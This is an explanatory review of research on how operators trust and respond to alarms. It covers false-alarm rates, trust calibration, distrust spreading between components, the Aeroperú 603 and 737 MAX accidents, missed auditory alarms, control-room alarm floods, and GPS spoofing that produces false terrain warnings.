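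This seems to be because controllers did not depend on the alert to find conflicts. They often saw the problem on the radar and changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. Their position was much like that of Manzey's participants who had a check available, except that the controllers checked in advance. When the geometry of a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied on the alerting system more but complied with it less.

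An unanswered alert is poor evidence of a cry-wolf effect. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a study for the FAA by Friedman-Berg and colleagues, found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, and that many of the alerts were very brief. They estimated the nuisance rate partly from how often controllers responded, so their figures cannot show whether nuisance alerts cause controllers to stop responding.

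The controller study compared only centres with many false alerts, so it cannot show how controllers would behave with very few. Even at the worst centre, about 42% of alerts were true, well above the level at which most of Manzey's participants gave up on alarms. The study also covered only en route centres, so its result may not hold for an airport tower such as the one at Reagan National.

Hosp alarms are much worse. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive care patients at one US hospital over 31 days. Most of the more than 2.5 million alarms were silent messages on a screen, but the audible ones still came to 187 per bed per day. Experts reviewed 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged about 89% of them false.

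Such counts are the usual evidence for alarm fatigue, in which people respond less because they face many alarms that mostly need no action, but the counts don't measure that drop in response. Wickens and colleagues nevertheless treat a causal link between false alarms and cry-wolf behaviour in health care as established, and contrast it with their own result. Working conditions may explain the difference. A nurse may have to leave one patient to check an alarm on another, and the next alarm will soon follow. This is closer to Manzey's fourth experiment, which included an extra task, than to the work of a controller who is already watching the aircraft on a screen.

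### The 70% figure

The usual estimate is that an alarm stops being useful below about 70% reliability. This figure comes from a review by Wickens and Dixon (2007) of 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people doing the same task without one. Performance with the aid fell as its reliability fell, and below about 70% people did better on their own. Reliability explained only 41% of the variation in the results.

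Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise more formally for the FAA, using 12 studies. Their estimate was similar, at 65%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so the data are compatible with an aid being useful even when it is wrong more often than right.

The figure is also the share of all judgements that are correct, including correct silences, rather than the share of alarms that are true. For a rare hazard, the two can differ greatly. The detector in the first worked example was correct in 98% of all checks, although fewer than 5% of its alarms were true. It would easily pass a 70% test and still produce the conditions for a cry-wolf effect. Rein and colleagues had this problem when assessing a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft. Its accuracy was above the whole confidence interval when they counted a large number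 of correct silences and below it when they counted none. They looked for a minimum PPV instead, but the studies showed no reliable relationship between PPV and the benefit of an aid.

Schuler's meta-analysis examined how people use an aid while also working on a second task. As the positive predictive value (PPV) of alarms rises, people obey more alarms without checking and check fewer of them. The two trend lines cross at a PPV of about 70%. When the aid is silent, the corresponding lines cross at a negative predictive value (NPV) of about 60%. Schuler notes that the 70% figure is close to Wickens and Dixon's, and concludes that operators check when they should.

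The agreement may be a coincidence, because Wickens and Dixon's figure is the overall reliability at which an aid starts to improve performance, while Schuler's is the PPV at which people stop checking. The data on checking alarms came from only three publications, and the data on checking when no alarm sounded came from two. Manzey's experiments also cast doubt on a fixed crossing point. At a PPV of 0.7, participants with one other task mostly checked the alarm, but those with two mostly obeyed it at once. The detector and the odds were the same, so the difference came from the participants' workload.

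## Whether trust adjusts to the mode or spreads across the system

In Manzey's cry-wolf experiments, each participant's alarm had the same reliability throughout. A fallback mode can change an alarm's reliability in the middle of a shift, so an operator who has learned how reliable the alarm is in normal mode needs a second estimate for the fallback mode and has to know when to use it. The experiments closest to this situation mostly used decision aids, which recommend an answer every time, instead of alarms, which are usually silent. Most participants revised their trust as the automation got better or worse, but often slowly. Other experiments found that one unreliable device can lower trust in the reliable ones around it.

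### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three terms for how well trust fits the automation. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. An operator is poorly calibrated if they dismiss an alarm as almost always false when it is right half the times it sounds.

Resolution is how precisely an operator's trust reflects differences in capability. Suppose three alarms in a control room are correct 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. An operator who thinks each one is correct about half the time has poor resolution, even though that is the right average for the three.

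Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each component and mode according to its own record. A pilot might believe a stall warning more readily in alternate law than in normal law, and not let a faulty fuel gauge affect either judgement. With high temporal specificity, trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. On Flight 447, the stall warning's data recovered after about a minute, while the aircraft stayed in alternate law. A pilot whose trust stayed the same throughout alternate law would have missed that improvement.

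The operator in the earlier example who pooled the alarms from both modes was well calibrated on average, since 12% of all the alarms were true. But the operator's trust lacked functional specificity, because it used the same figure for both modes, and 12% was much too low for the fallback mode.

Lee and See cite studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability and other people's changed little. They also describe a 1993 experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 19%. This may be because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust both up and down, an explanation Lee and See say needs further study.

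### Reliability that depends on the situation

Some changes in reliability are predictable. Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, gave air traffic controllers in a simulation a tool that helped them detect conflicts between aircraft. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so when certain aircraft deviated from their flight plans. The experiment was meant to test whether training could keep controllers' trust in line with the situation. A controller who knows that the tool depends on flight plans can expect it to do worse when aircraft leave them, even before seeing it make errors. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, studied how reliability that varies with context affects which failures people catch and where they look.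 Both experiments concerned the reliability of automation in general, though Masalonis's tool was close to an alarm because it detected a hazard.

Railway signallers appear to make such distinctions at work. *Understanding Is Key* surveyed signallers who use software that sets routes for trains automatically. They all agreed that it performs well in normal running, but strongly disagreed that it works well when services are disrupted. Their overall trust was neutral on average, despite these very different opinions. The paper suggests that signallers may trust the software in a known set of situations and take manual control or inhibit it in others.

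The survey recorded the signallers' opinions, so it does not show how closely their actions followed them. Signallers can also see that trains are running late, a cue that many operators of systems with a fallback mode lack. The officers of the Royal Majesty, for example, had no such cue on their central console.

### How quickly an estimate catches up

An operator who cannot predict an alarm's reliability has to learn it from experience. A common model of this kind of learning is the delta rule, in which each new outcome moves the estimate by a fixed fraction of the error:

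new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

For an alarm, the outcome is 1 if it was true and 0 if it was false. The learning rate, α, is the fraction.

The operator who pooled the alarms enters the fallback mode believing that 12% of them are true. The real figure there is 50%, and responding is worthwhile above 20%. With a learning rate of 0.05, one true alarm raises the estimate from 12% to 16.4%, and one false alarm lowers it to 11.4%. Averaged over all possible sequences, the estimate after n alarms is

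0.50 − 0.38 × 0.95ⁿ

The expected estimate is 19.0% after four alarms and 20.6% after five, so it first passes the 20% threshold at the fifth alarm. An individual operator's estimate may be higher or lower. After five alarms, it is above 20% only if at least three of them were true, which has a probability of one half.

An operator who ignores those five alarms will miss an average of 2.5 real hazards. If each missed hazard counts as four units of loss and each needless response as one, the average loss is 10 units for ignoring all five alarms and 2.5 for responding to all of them.

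The operator's estimate of the share of alarms that are true takes longer to adjust when the system returns to normal mode than when it enters the fallback mode. If a long spell in the fallback mode has raised the estimate to 50%, it takes about 26 alarms in normal mode, where 9% are true, for the expected estimate to fall below 20%. The operator will answer nearly all of those alarms needlessly, and by the next fallback the estimate will be too low again. An operator who kept a separate estimate for each mode would avoid both delays by starting from the one learned the last time the system was in that mode.

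All of this assumes that the operator finds out which alarms were true, which is often impossible. A pilot who descends on hearing a collision alarm may never know whether the aircraft would have hit anything, and an operator who ignores an alarm may not notice a hazard that goes away on its own.

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) compared the delta rule with six other models of learning, using data from 240 students in three earlier experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues. The students classified ships on a display, received a recommendation from an automated aid and then learned whether it was right. After each ship, they used a slider to estimate how likely the aid was to be right next time. In most conditions, the aid's reliability changed without warning, for instance from 90% to 50% and back. On average, the students'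 estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it and never fully caught up.

The model that fitted best overall runs two delta rules at once, one slow and one fast. It uses the slow estimate by default and switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a set amount, which suggests that something has changed. Across the eight conditions, the average slow learning rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 and the average fast rate from 0.11 to 0.44. With the slow rates alone, the operator in the example would need between 6 and 24 alarms to pass the threshold.

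The fast estimate would shorten that delay but make the operator erratic. One group in the first experiment had an average slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.38 and a switching point of 0.35. An operator with those values who started at an estimate of 12% would jump to 66% after two true alarms in a row. A single false alarm would then bring the estimate back to 17%, and the operator would ignore the next alarm.

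Not everyone learned in this way. For 83% of the students, one of the models clearly fitted their answers better than the others. Among these students, the share whose answers best fitted a model with no learning ranged from 7% to 47% across conditions, and was highest where the aid's reliability fell only from 90% to 70%. Some of those who showed no learning may not have been trying to follow the aid, but others may have missed a modest change.

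These experiments varied the overall accuracy of an aid, not the share of an alarm's warnings that were true. The students had no other task and received feedback every time, so operators at work would probably learn more slowly. The display also did not indicate which level of reliability applied, so the results cannot show whether people would keep a separate estimate for each mode if a light indicated which one was active.

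### Trust after each success and failure

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured trust itself at the same fine scale. They asked 75 people to pick out pictures they had seen before, with advice from an aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. After each of 40 trials, participants rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. Correct advice raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, while wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0 points.

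The delta rule produces a similar pattern without the usual assumption that people weigh failures more heavily than successes. Someone who believes an aid is right 75% of the time is off by 0.25 when it is right and by 0.75 when it is wrong, so an error moves the estimate three times as far. Under the same rule, the reverse holds for an alarm that is usually false. If someone believes it is right 12% of the time, a true alarm moves the estimate about seven times as far as a false one. It would therefore be risky to assume from this experiment that a bad reputation is always harder to lose than a good one.

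Participants also judged the aid by the outcome. When their first answer was right, wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong, but by 3.7 points if it was still right. If alarms work the same way, a false alarm that an operator quickly exposes by checking another instrument should lower trust less than one that leads to a needless emergency manoeuvre.

*Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, provides better evidence that trust in automation is hard to restore after poor performance. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange, with an aid whose reliability changed over 300 trials. Trust fell, as expected, when the aid's reliability dropped from 100% to 50%, but it also fell when reliability rose from 50% to 100%. In a second experiment, the aid started at 70% reliability, and trust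 rose as the aid improved.

Participants received no direct feedback on the aid's answers or their own. Those who started with an aid that was no better than chance may have stopped considering its advice, leaving them little chance to notice when it improved. Operators could likewise fail to notice when a fallback makes an alarm more credible if it is mostly false in normal mode. However, the researchers varied the reliability of recommendations, not alarms, and did so gradually, whereas a mode change can be sudden.

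### What operators expect before they have any experience

Many fallback modes are so rare that an operator enters one with no experience of its alarms, only an expectation from training or a manual. In the third dataset that Strickland and colleagues analysed, experimenters first told students that the aid had been 90% reliable in the past. Under the best-fitting model, their average starting estimates were between 77% and 84%. In the other two experiments, where students received no figure, the averages ranged from 58% to 78%. Telling people the reliability seems to have raised their expectations, though not to 90%. The comparison is rough because it involves different experiments, and because the response slider returned to 50% before every answer, which may have drawn answers towards the middle.

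*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* tested expectations about false alarms in an automated target recognition system. Participants who learned the system's false alarm rate in advance trusted it more than those who did not, but trust did not differ between versions with high and low false alarm rates.

This may have been reasonable, because the two versions were equally reliable overall. But the version with more false alarms would have had a lower PPV, so its alarms would have deserved less belief. Asking people how much they trust a system may therefore reveal little about how they will respond to its alarms. To guide that response, a manual would do better to give the share of alarms that are true in each mode.

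### Distrust that spreads to other devices

A fallback often begins when one component fails while others continue to work. Operators with system-wide trust treat several aids as one, so the failure of one lowers their trust in all of them. With component-specific trust, they judge each aid by its own performance.

*System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (Keller and Rice, 2009) tested whether people trust each aid separately or the system as a whole. Participants flew a simulated unmanned aircraft while watching two gauges for failures. Each gauge had an automated aid that was 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition. An unreliable aid lowered trust in a perfect one beside it. The sample was small, and with only two gauges, the faulty aid made up half the system.

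Later experiments used more gauges. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four, with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Participants performed better overall when they received information and feedback about the aids, but they still largely treated the aids as a unit.

Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark increased the number of gauges to eight in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013). This experiment is closer to the alarm case because the faulty aid produced either false alarms or misses. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, describe the same arrangement of one 70% reliable aid and seven perfect ones. Both kinds of error made people depend less on the perfect aids, but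 false alarms had a larger effect on both compliance and reliance. Simple averaging across the aids cannot explain this difference, because the faulty aid was wrong equally often in both versions.

The effect also appears when people only imagine a failure. In *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) asked 120 Americans to picture a trip in a rental car. For one group, the low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. This group also reported less trust in the car's other systems, including cruise control, power steering and antilock brakes, than people who pictured the same trip without the fault. A survey of 94 people, some of whom pictured oxygen masks dropping by mistake in an airliner, gave a similar result. In both surveys, people who said they felt more negative when automation fails lost more trust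 in the unrelated devices. Neither survey shows what drivers or pilots would do.

Making the devices easier to tell apart does not always stop distrust of one from spreading to the others. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes an experiment in which Kluck and colleagues gave people four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape, and distrust still spread from the unreliable one. In another experiment by Walliser and colleagues, separate feedback on each component reduced the spread but did not stop it.

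Lopez and colleagues asked 82 students to set the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, by hand or through a voice assistant. Half the students heard the same voice in every room, and the rest heard a different voice in each. After a first block without errors, the living room's assistant dropped to 60% reliability. Average trust in it fell from 47 to 21 out of 100 with one voice and from 45 to 24 with four. Trust in the other rooms' assistants stayed about the same with four voices but rose from about 46 to about 65 with one.

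The researchers interpret that rise as a form of system-wide trust, since one component's failure changed opinions of the others. But spreading distrust would have lowered those opinions. The rise could be a contrast effect, in which the other rooms looked better beside a bad one, or students may have been learning that those rooms were reliable. The number of voices also did not affect how often students used the automation, so the experiment only weakly supports separate voices as a remedy.

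Experience may matter more. Lopez and colleagues note that most participants in this research are students with less than an hour's practice. In older experiments by Lee and Moray, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. Their trust in one subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the others. Those experiments lasted several days. Lopez and colleagues identify only one other study that did, by Lewandowsky and colleagues, and all three are among the few that found component-specific trust. There is also some evidence from professionals in PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, which reports that experienced fighter pilots could distinguish reliable drones from unreliable ones, limiting the spread of distrust.

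People with similar experience also differ. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) describes a study by Chung and Yang in which people rated one automated teammate in the presence of another. Some let their opinion of one spill over to the other, some judged the two separately, and some showed a contrast effect. Spillover was more common than contrast. Averaging over such a group can make system-wide trust look universal when only some members show it.

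### When spreading distrust is reasonable

Suppose a ship loses its GPS signal and the navigation system falls back to an estimated position. The depth alarm uses an echo sounder, which measures the depth under the keel with sound pulses and needs no satellites. If the alarm then sounds, an officer with component-specific trust will take it seriously, but one whose distrust has spread may mistake it for another symptom of failing electronics. This would be dangerous because a ship with an uncertain position is more likely to be in shallow water.

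Distrust of one component may reasonably spread to others because components often share sensors, wiring or power, so a fault in one is evidence that the others may be faulty too. Lopez and colleagues add that a designer may want distrust to spread, for instance in a processing plant that is safe only when every subsystem works.

How much distrust is reasonable depends on how likely it is that the fault has reached the alarm. The earlier example gave two versions of the alarm in the fallback mode, a sound one with a PPV of 50% and a damaged one with a PPV of about 5%. An operator who does not know which version is sounding has to allow for both:

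| Chance that the fault has reached the alarm | Chance that a single alarm is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 25% | 22% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 100% | 5% |

With the same losses as before, the operator should still respond until the chance that the alarm is damaged exceeds about 29%. Some distrust is therefore justified, but suspecting damage is not enough reason to ignore the alarm. Further alarms will help show whether it is damaged, because a damaged alarm goes off in almost half of all checks and an undamaged one in fewer than one in ten.

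In the eight-gauge experiments the other aids were perfect, so any lasting distrust of them was a mistake. Early distrust was more understandable because participants had little evidence about each aid. It is harder to judge whether distrust would be a mistake in the imagined rental car, since a broken fuel light is not direct evidence about the brakes but may be a sign that the rental company neglects its cars.

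Even when components share an input, a fault in that input may affect missed alarms and false alarms differently. On Flight 447, the blocked Pitot probes could make the stall warning miss a stall but did not make it sound too early. A pilot who knew this would have kept believing the warning when it sounded but stopped taking its silence to mean that the aircraft was not stalled.

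## Unheard, contradictory and false warnings when shared data fail

A single bad measurement can set off several alarms within seconds, because aircraft and industrial plants feed the same data to many systems. The operator then has to sort the true alarms from the false ones while taking over work from the automation. Three Boeing accidents show how hard this is. In all three, pilots felt the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. The warning was almost certainly true in the first accident and false in the other two.

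### Aeroperú 603

Shortly after midnight on October 2, 1996, an Aeroperú Boeing 757 took off from Lima for Santiago. Maintenance staff had put masking tape over its static ports, the openings used to measure outside air pressure, while polishing the fuselage, and nobody had removed it. The captain missed the tape on his inspection. According to Albright, on the aviation site Code7700, the ports are about 15 feet above the ground and the tape matched the colour around them. The aircraft hit the Pacific 29 minutes after take-off, killing all 70 people on board.

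An altimeter converts static pressure to height, and an airspeed indicator subtracts static pressure from the pressure in the Pitot tube. If tape traps the air in the static system, the indicated speed is too low above the height that matches the trapped pressure and too high below it. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-23A N52AW, Wednesday 2 October 1996* records that both height and speed read too low just after take-off. The altimeter readings later rose, presumably because some air leaked past the tape. When the aircraft hit the water at 260 knots, the captain's instruments showed 9,500 feet and 450 knots.

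Those two errors are consistent with each other. In a standard atmosphere, the pressure is 1,013 hectopascals at sea level and about 710 at 9,500 feet. Flying at 260 knots adds about 114 hectopascals in the Pitot tube, for a total of about 1,127 at sea level. The airspeed indicator would have subtracted 710 from that total when it should have subtracted 1,013. The difference of 417 hectopascals corresponds to about 475 knots, close to what the captain saw.

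The same false speed went to several alarms, but two others did not use it:

| Alarm | Main input | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Windshear | Airspeed, among others | Probably not, since the wind was calm at take-off |
| Rudder ratio and Mach trim | Airspeed | A symptom of the bad data |
| Overspeed | Airspeed | No |
| Stick shaker | Vanes that measure the angle of attack | Almost certainly |
| "Too low, terrain" | Radio altimeter, which bounces radio waves off the surface | Yes |

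According to *B752, en-route, vicinity Chancay Peru, 1996*, tests after the accident showed that the stall warning, ground-proximity warning and radio altimeters had all been in working order.

The overspeed warning first sounded about 15 minutes into the flight. The captain had the engines at idle and the speedbrakes out, yet the indicated speed kept rising. Two minutes later the stick shaker also started. The copilot told the captain that they were stalling, and the captain answered, "We are not stalling! It's fictitious, it's fictitious." When the copilot objected, the captain replied that they were holding 9,500 feet even with the speedbrakes out, but that altitude reading came from the blocked ports.

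At that altitude an airliner in steady flight cannot be both close to a stall and above its maximum speed, so at least one warning was false. Other evidence suggested that the stall warning was real. With the engines at idle and the speedbrakes out, the aircraft should have been slowing down, and the controller's radar showed a ground speed of 280 knots when the display showed 350. The copilot had said "it can't be overspeed" within seconds of the first stall warning, but he later told the controller that they still had an overspeed.

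A few minutes later, the ground-proximity system sounded "too low, terrain" 22 times in 45 seconds. The crew turned left, and the copilot asked the controller how this could happen at 10,000 feet. The controller confirmed 10,000 feet, but the figure on the controller's screen came from the aircraft's own transponder, which was transmitting the faulty altitude. The controller would have read out the same number even if the aircraft had been just above the sea, so the answer should not have changed anyone's estimate of the height.

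Albright writes that the pilots refused to believe the terrain warning because they were over the ocean. In the transcript they seem less certain than that, since they turned and kept asking questions. They tried to verify the alarm, as most of the participants in Manzey's experiments did, but those participants had a check that was always right. The warning returned 40 seconds before impact, and the copilot spent part of that time asking for the altitude again. The radio altimeters could have settled the question. The official investigators faulted the captain for not noticing them and for not following the procedure for ground-proximity alarms, and the copilot for not being more insistent.

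Aeroperú 603 is a much clearer case of a crew wrongly dismissing a warning than Air France 447, because the captain said aloud that the stall warning was false. The rudder ratio and Mach trim warnings, which recurred throughout the flight, made the stall warning easier to dismiss. Albright quotes the official report's finding that these recurring warnings saturated and bewildered the crew, who then paid no attention to the genuine alarms.

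Another 757 had crashed eight months earlier with a similar mix of alarms. FAA's *Boeing 757-200* describes how the captain's airspeed indicator read too high and triggered an overspeed warning. The crew correctly believed the warning was false and switched it off, but the stick shaker then activated, and investigators found that the conflicting warnings had confused the crew. The official report on that accident came out three weeks after the Aeroperú crash. Albright concludes that pilots who doubt their airspeed and altitude readings should trust the stick shaker more, since it uses neither.

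### The 737 MAX accidents

That lesson would have misled the crews of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, because the sensor that triggered the stick shaker had itself failed. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Ejere on March 10, 2019, killing 157. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the faulty sensor on the captain's side read about 20 degrees higher than the sensor on the other side on the Lion Air flight, and about 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian flight.

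The captain's stick shaker started during or just after take-off. His airspeed and altitude displays also began to read lower than the copilot's, because the aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct their pressure readings. These differences triggered two further alerts, IAS DISAGREE for airspeed and ALT DISAGREE for altitude. Both alerts were accurate, but neither indicated the cause.

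The false angle reading also activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from one sensor was enough to trigger it. If the pilots moved the stabiliser back with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight, this happened more than 20 times in six minutes.

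Boeing had used a flight simulator to test how pilots would cope with an unwanted MCAS command. Its engineers moved the stabiliser at the speed and for the duration that MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose dropping. But the engineers did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause such a command, so the pilots did not have to deal with the stick shaker or disagree alerts. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it at once without exceptional skill, and follow the memorised procedure if it continued. It therefore classed the failure as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

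The NTSB found that these assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several simultaneous alerts. It compared the crews' difficulties with those on Air France 447, where the cockpit was saturated with alerts. It examined the two accident flights and the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, and none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. In an NTSB statement, the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the assumptions and the crews' experience. The NTSB also noted in the statement that its report does not analyse what the accident pilots did.

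The previous Lion Air flight had the same 20-degree error and a stick shaker that ran from take-off to landing. After several nose-down movements, the crew noticed the pattern, and the captain used two switches to cut electric power to the stabiliser. When he restored it, the problem came straight back, so he cut it again and they finished the flight on manual trim. The Ethiopian crew discussed the same switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling back to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was working again, and another automatic nose-down movement followed.

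One crew flew a whole trip with a false stall warning, so the failure could be managed despite the alarms. On the Ethiopian flight, finding the right switches was not enough. It is harder to say how much of the delay the alarms caused, because the NTSB relied on three flights and on earlier research into stress and competing alerts. Its report did not compare pilots facing the MCAS failure with and without the stick shaker.

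### Pilots who do not hear the alarm

The captain of Aeroperú 603 knew that the stick shaker was active, but a crew that says nothing about an alarm may never have heard it. Inattentional deafness is the failure to notice an audible sound while concentrating on something else.

Dehais and colleagues tested whether pilots miss alarms while dealing with another hazard in *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*. They had 28 general aviation pilots make two landings in a flight simulator. An alarm sounded during both landings, one of which also involved windshear, a sudden change in the wind that is dangerous near the ground. All 28 pilots noticed the alarm on the landing without windshear, but 11 (39%) did not report it or react to it appropriately on the landing with windshear.

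The order of the landings made a large difference. Eight pilots who flew the windshear landing first missed the alarm during it, compared with only three who flew the easy landing first. Hearing the alarm once seems to have helped pilots hear it again, but many crews first encounter a given alarm in an emergency. Because the experiment relies partly on pilots' reports, some of those counted as missing the alarm may have heard it and then forgotten it. Pilots who heard it and decided to ignore it would probably have said so.

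Brain recordings help to distinguish alarms that pilots don't hear from alarms that they hear and reject. In *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms*, Dehais's group put 13 pilots in a moving simulator and recorded their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). Under high workload the pilots missed 58% of the alarms. Missed alarms produced a weaker N100, a brain response about a tenth of a second after a sound, and a weaker P300, a later response linked to attention, than detected ones. A pilot who heard an alarm and then rejected it would presumably show a normal N100, so the weaker N100 suggests that pilots missed many of the alarms at the stage of hearing, before they could form a belief about them.

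In *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness*, Callan, Gateau and colleagues (2018) repeated the test in a real aircraft. Thirteen pilots flew a small four-seater for about an hour while an instructor staged engine failures, diversions and low circuits. Every few seconds they heard one of two types of chirp, and they had to press a button for the rarer type, which made up a fifth of the total. On average they caught 62% of these targets, with individual scores from 35% to 84%. They tended to miss them while manoeuvring. The early brain response was again weaker for missed chirps, and brain rhythms aligned with the sound less consistently between about 0.12 and 0.23 seconds after it began.

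These miss rates do not apply directly to cockpit warnings. Callan and colleagues excluded five other participants, in some cases because they had missed too few chirps to analyse, which would raise the average miss rate. The chirps also had no bearing on flight safety, whereas a stall warning does, and it repeats, is often louder and comes with other cues. The pilots misjudged their own scores by an average of 13 percentage points, so a crew's memory of what it heard is unreliable.

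Aircraft might one day use EEG to detect when a pilot has missed an alarm. Dehais's group could distinguish missed from detected alarms with 72% accuracy. Massé, Bartheye and Fabre (2022), in *Classification of Electrophysiological Signatures With Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reached 76% with a program trained on all their participants and 91% for one person with a program trained on that person alone. Such a detector would have the same base-rate problem as any other alarm. If pilots missed one alarm in ten and the detector classified both missed and detected alarms correctly 72% of the time, only about 22% of its reports of a missed alarm would be correct.

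### Alarm floods in a control room

Operators can also hear every alarm and still fail to find the one that matters. This can happen during an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than anyone can deal with them. A single fault often starts the flood, because each connected system raises its own alarm as the effects reach it.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, studied alarm floods in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They had 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, in four groups of 23. The first group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had a system that filtered out the less critical alarms. The third had this system and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus an AI adviser. Each participant dealt with three failures. Only the last, a fault in the reactor's cooling, produced an alarm flood, and the participant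 had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

Filtering made little difference in the first two scenarios. In the flood, operators with filtered alarms made fewer errors and kept the reactor under control for longer. The paper treats their longer "response time" as a drawback, but in this scenario it measures how long the operator prevented overheating, so a longer time was better. The evidence is only moderately strong. Of about 30 comparisons between these two groups, seven looked significant, and one or two would by chance. The difference in error rates was among the weaker of the seven (p = 0.034).

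The study's main aim was to predict whether an operator would respond correctly, using only data that a plant already logs. These include how soon the operator switches a control to manual, how many displays and procedures they open, and how many alarms they silence or acknowledge. The researchers used logistic regression, which gives each measure a weight and converts the weighted sum z into a probability of error:

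P(error) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

They added measures one at a time and kept those that improved the prediction. They then built a Bayesian network, a model of how the measures depend on one another, which can still give an estimate when some data are missing. The method identified several measures that help predict errors.

The meaning of those measures is less certain. The paper suggests that acknowledging many alarms may mean the operator has not picked out the critical one. Yet during the alarm flood, the group with filtered alarms acknowledged more of them and did better. Acknowledging an alarm takes one click, and the log does not record whether the operator understood it, dismissed it or just wanted the noise to stop. A system that learned from one alarm set-up might therefore misjudge operators using a different one, such as a fallback mode.

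### How a false position becomes a terrain warning

Since 2022, airliners have had to fly through areas where armed forces interfere with the Global Positioning System (GPS) and similar satellite systems, mainly to stop drones. Jamming drowns out the satellites' signals, which are very weak by the time they reach the ground. Spoofing replaces them with false ones. A jammed receiver usually reports that it has lost its position, but a spoofed one can report a wrong position with no sign of trouble.

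Aeroperú's terrain warning looked only at the height above whatever was directly below. Newer systems also look ahead, by comparing the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. Spoofing can turn that function into a source of false alarms in four steps:

1. The receiver locks on to the false signals and calculates a wrong position, altitude or time.
2. The terrain system takes that position directly. According to IFALPA (2025), the international pilots' federation, it uses the raw satellite data, so an accurate position from the aircraft's other sensors does not protect it.
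3. The system looks up the terrain around the false position and compares it with the aircraft's supposed height.
4. If the map shows high ground ahead, the system calls "Terrain ahead. Pull up!"

If spoofing places the aircraft over flat land or sea while it is actually heading for a mountain, the alarm fails to sound for the same reason. Spoofing therefore makes both an alarm and the absence of one less informative.

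An industry workgroup that studied GPS spoofing in 2024 called the degraded terrain warning its greatest safety concern. The group reported, in findings published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, that the warning system does not work correctly after spoofing, even when the GPS signal returns. The receiver may look normal to the crew while it still holds false data. Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija* (2026) reports that experts advise resetting all affected systems after every flight exposed to spoofing to clear their memory. Until that is done, the aircraft remains in a degraded mode that no display indicates, even after it leaves the conflict zone.

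About 900 flights a day experience interference, according to an estimate from Benoit Figuet, whose company tracks it (Hunt, 2026, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*). The estimate covers all effects of interference, and nobody has published a comparable figure for false terrain warnings. Finland recorded 421 cases of interference in the first two months of 2026, a rate about 50% higher than in 2025, when it recorded 1,704 over the whole year. In the week to November 25, 2026, EASA ranked the airspace controlled from Ankara as the most affected, followed by that of the Emirates.

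Official guidance now treats a false terrain warning as a symptom of spoofing. EASA lists it alongside shifts in the aircraft's clock and an abnormal gap between airspeed and ground speed, and Boeing (2026) lists similar effects that it has observed. In its risk assessment, IATA, the airlines' trade association, includes the terrain warning system among those that depend on satellite positions. According to Hunt, the FAA's 2026 guide warns that the map may jump by miles, or show an aircraft somewhere else when it is on the runway ready to take off. These lists give pilots a form of alarm validity information, because a terrain warning is more likely to be false if the clock and the map have also jumped. The warning may still be real, since a spoofed aircraft can still be flying towards a mountain.

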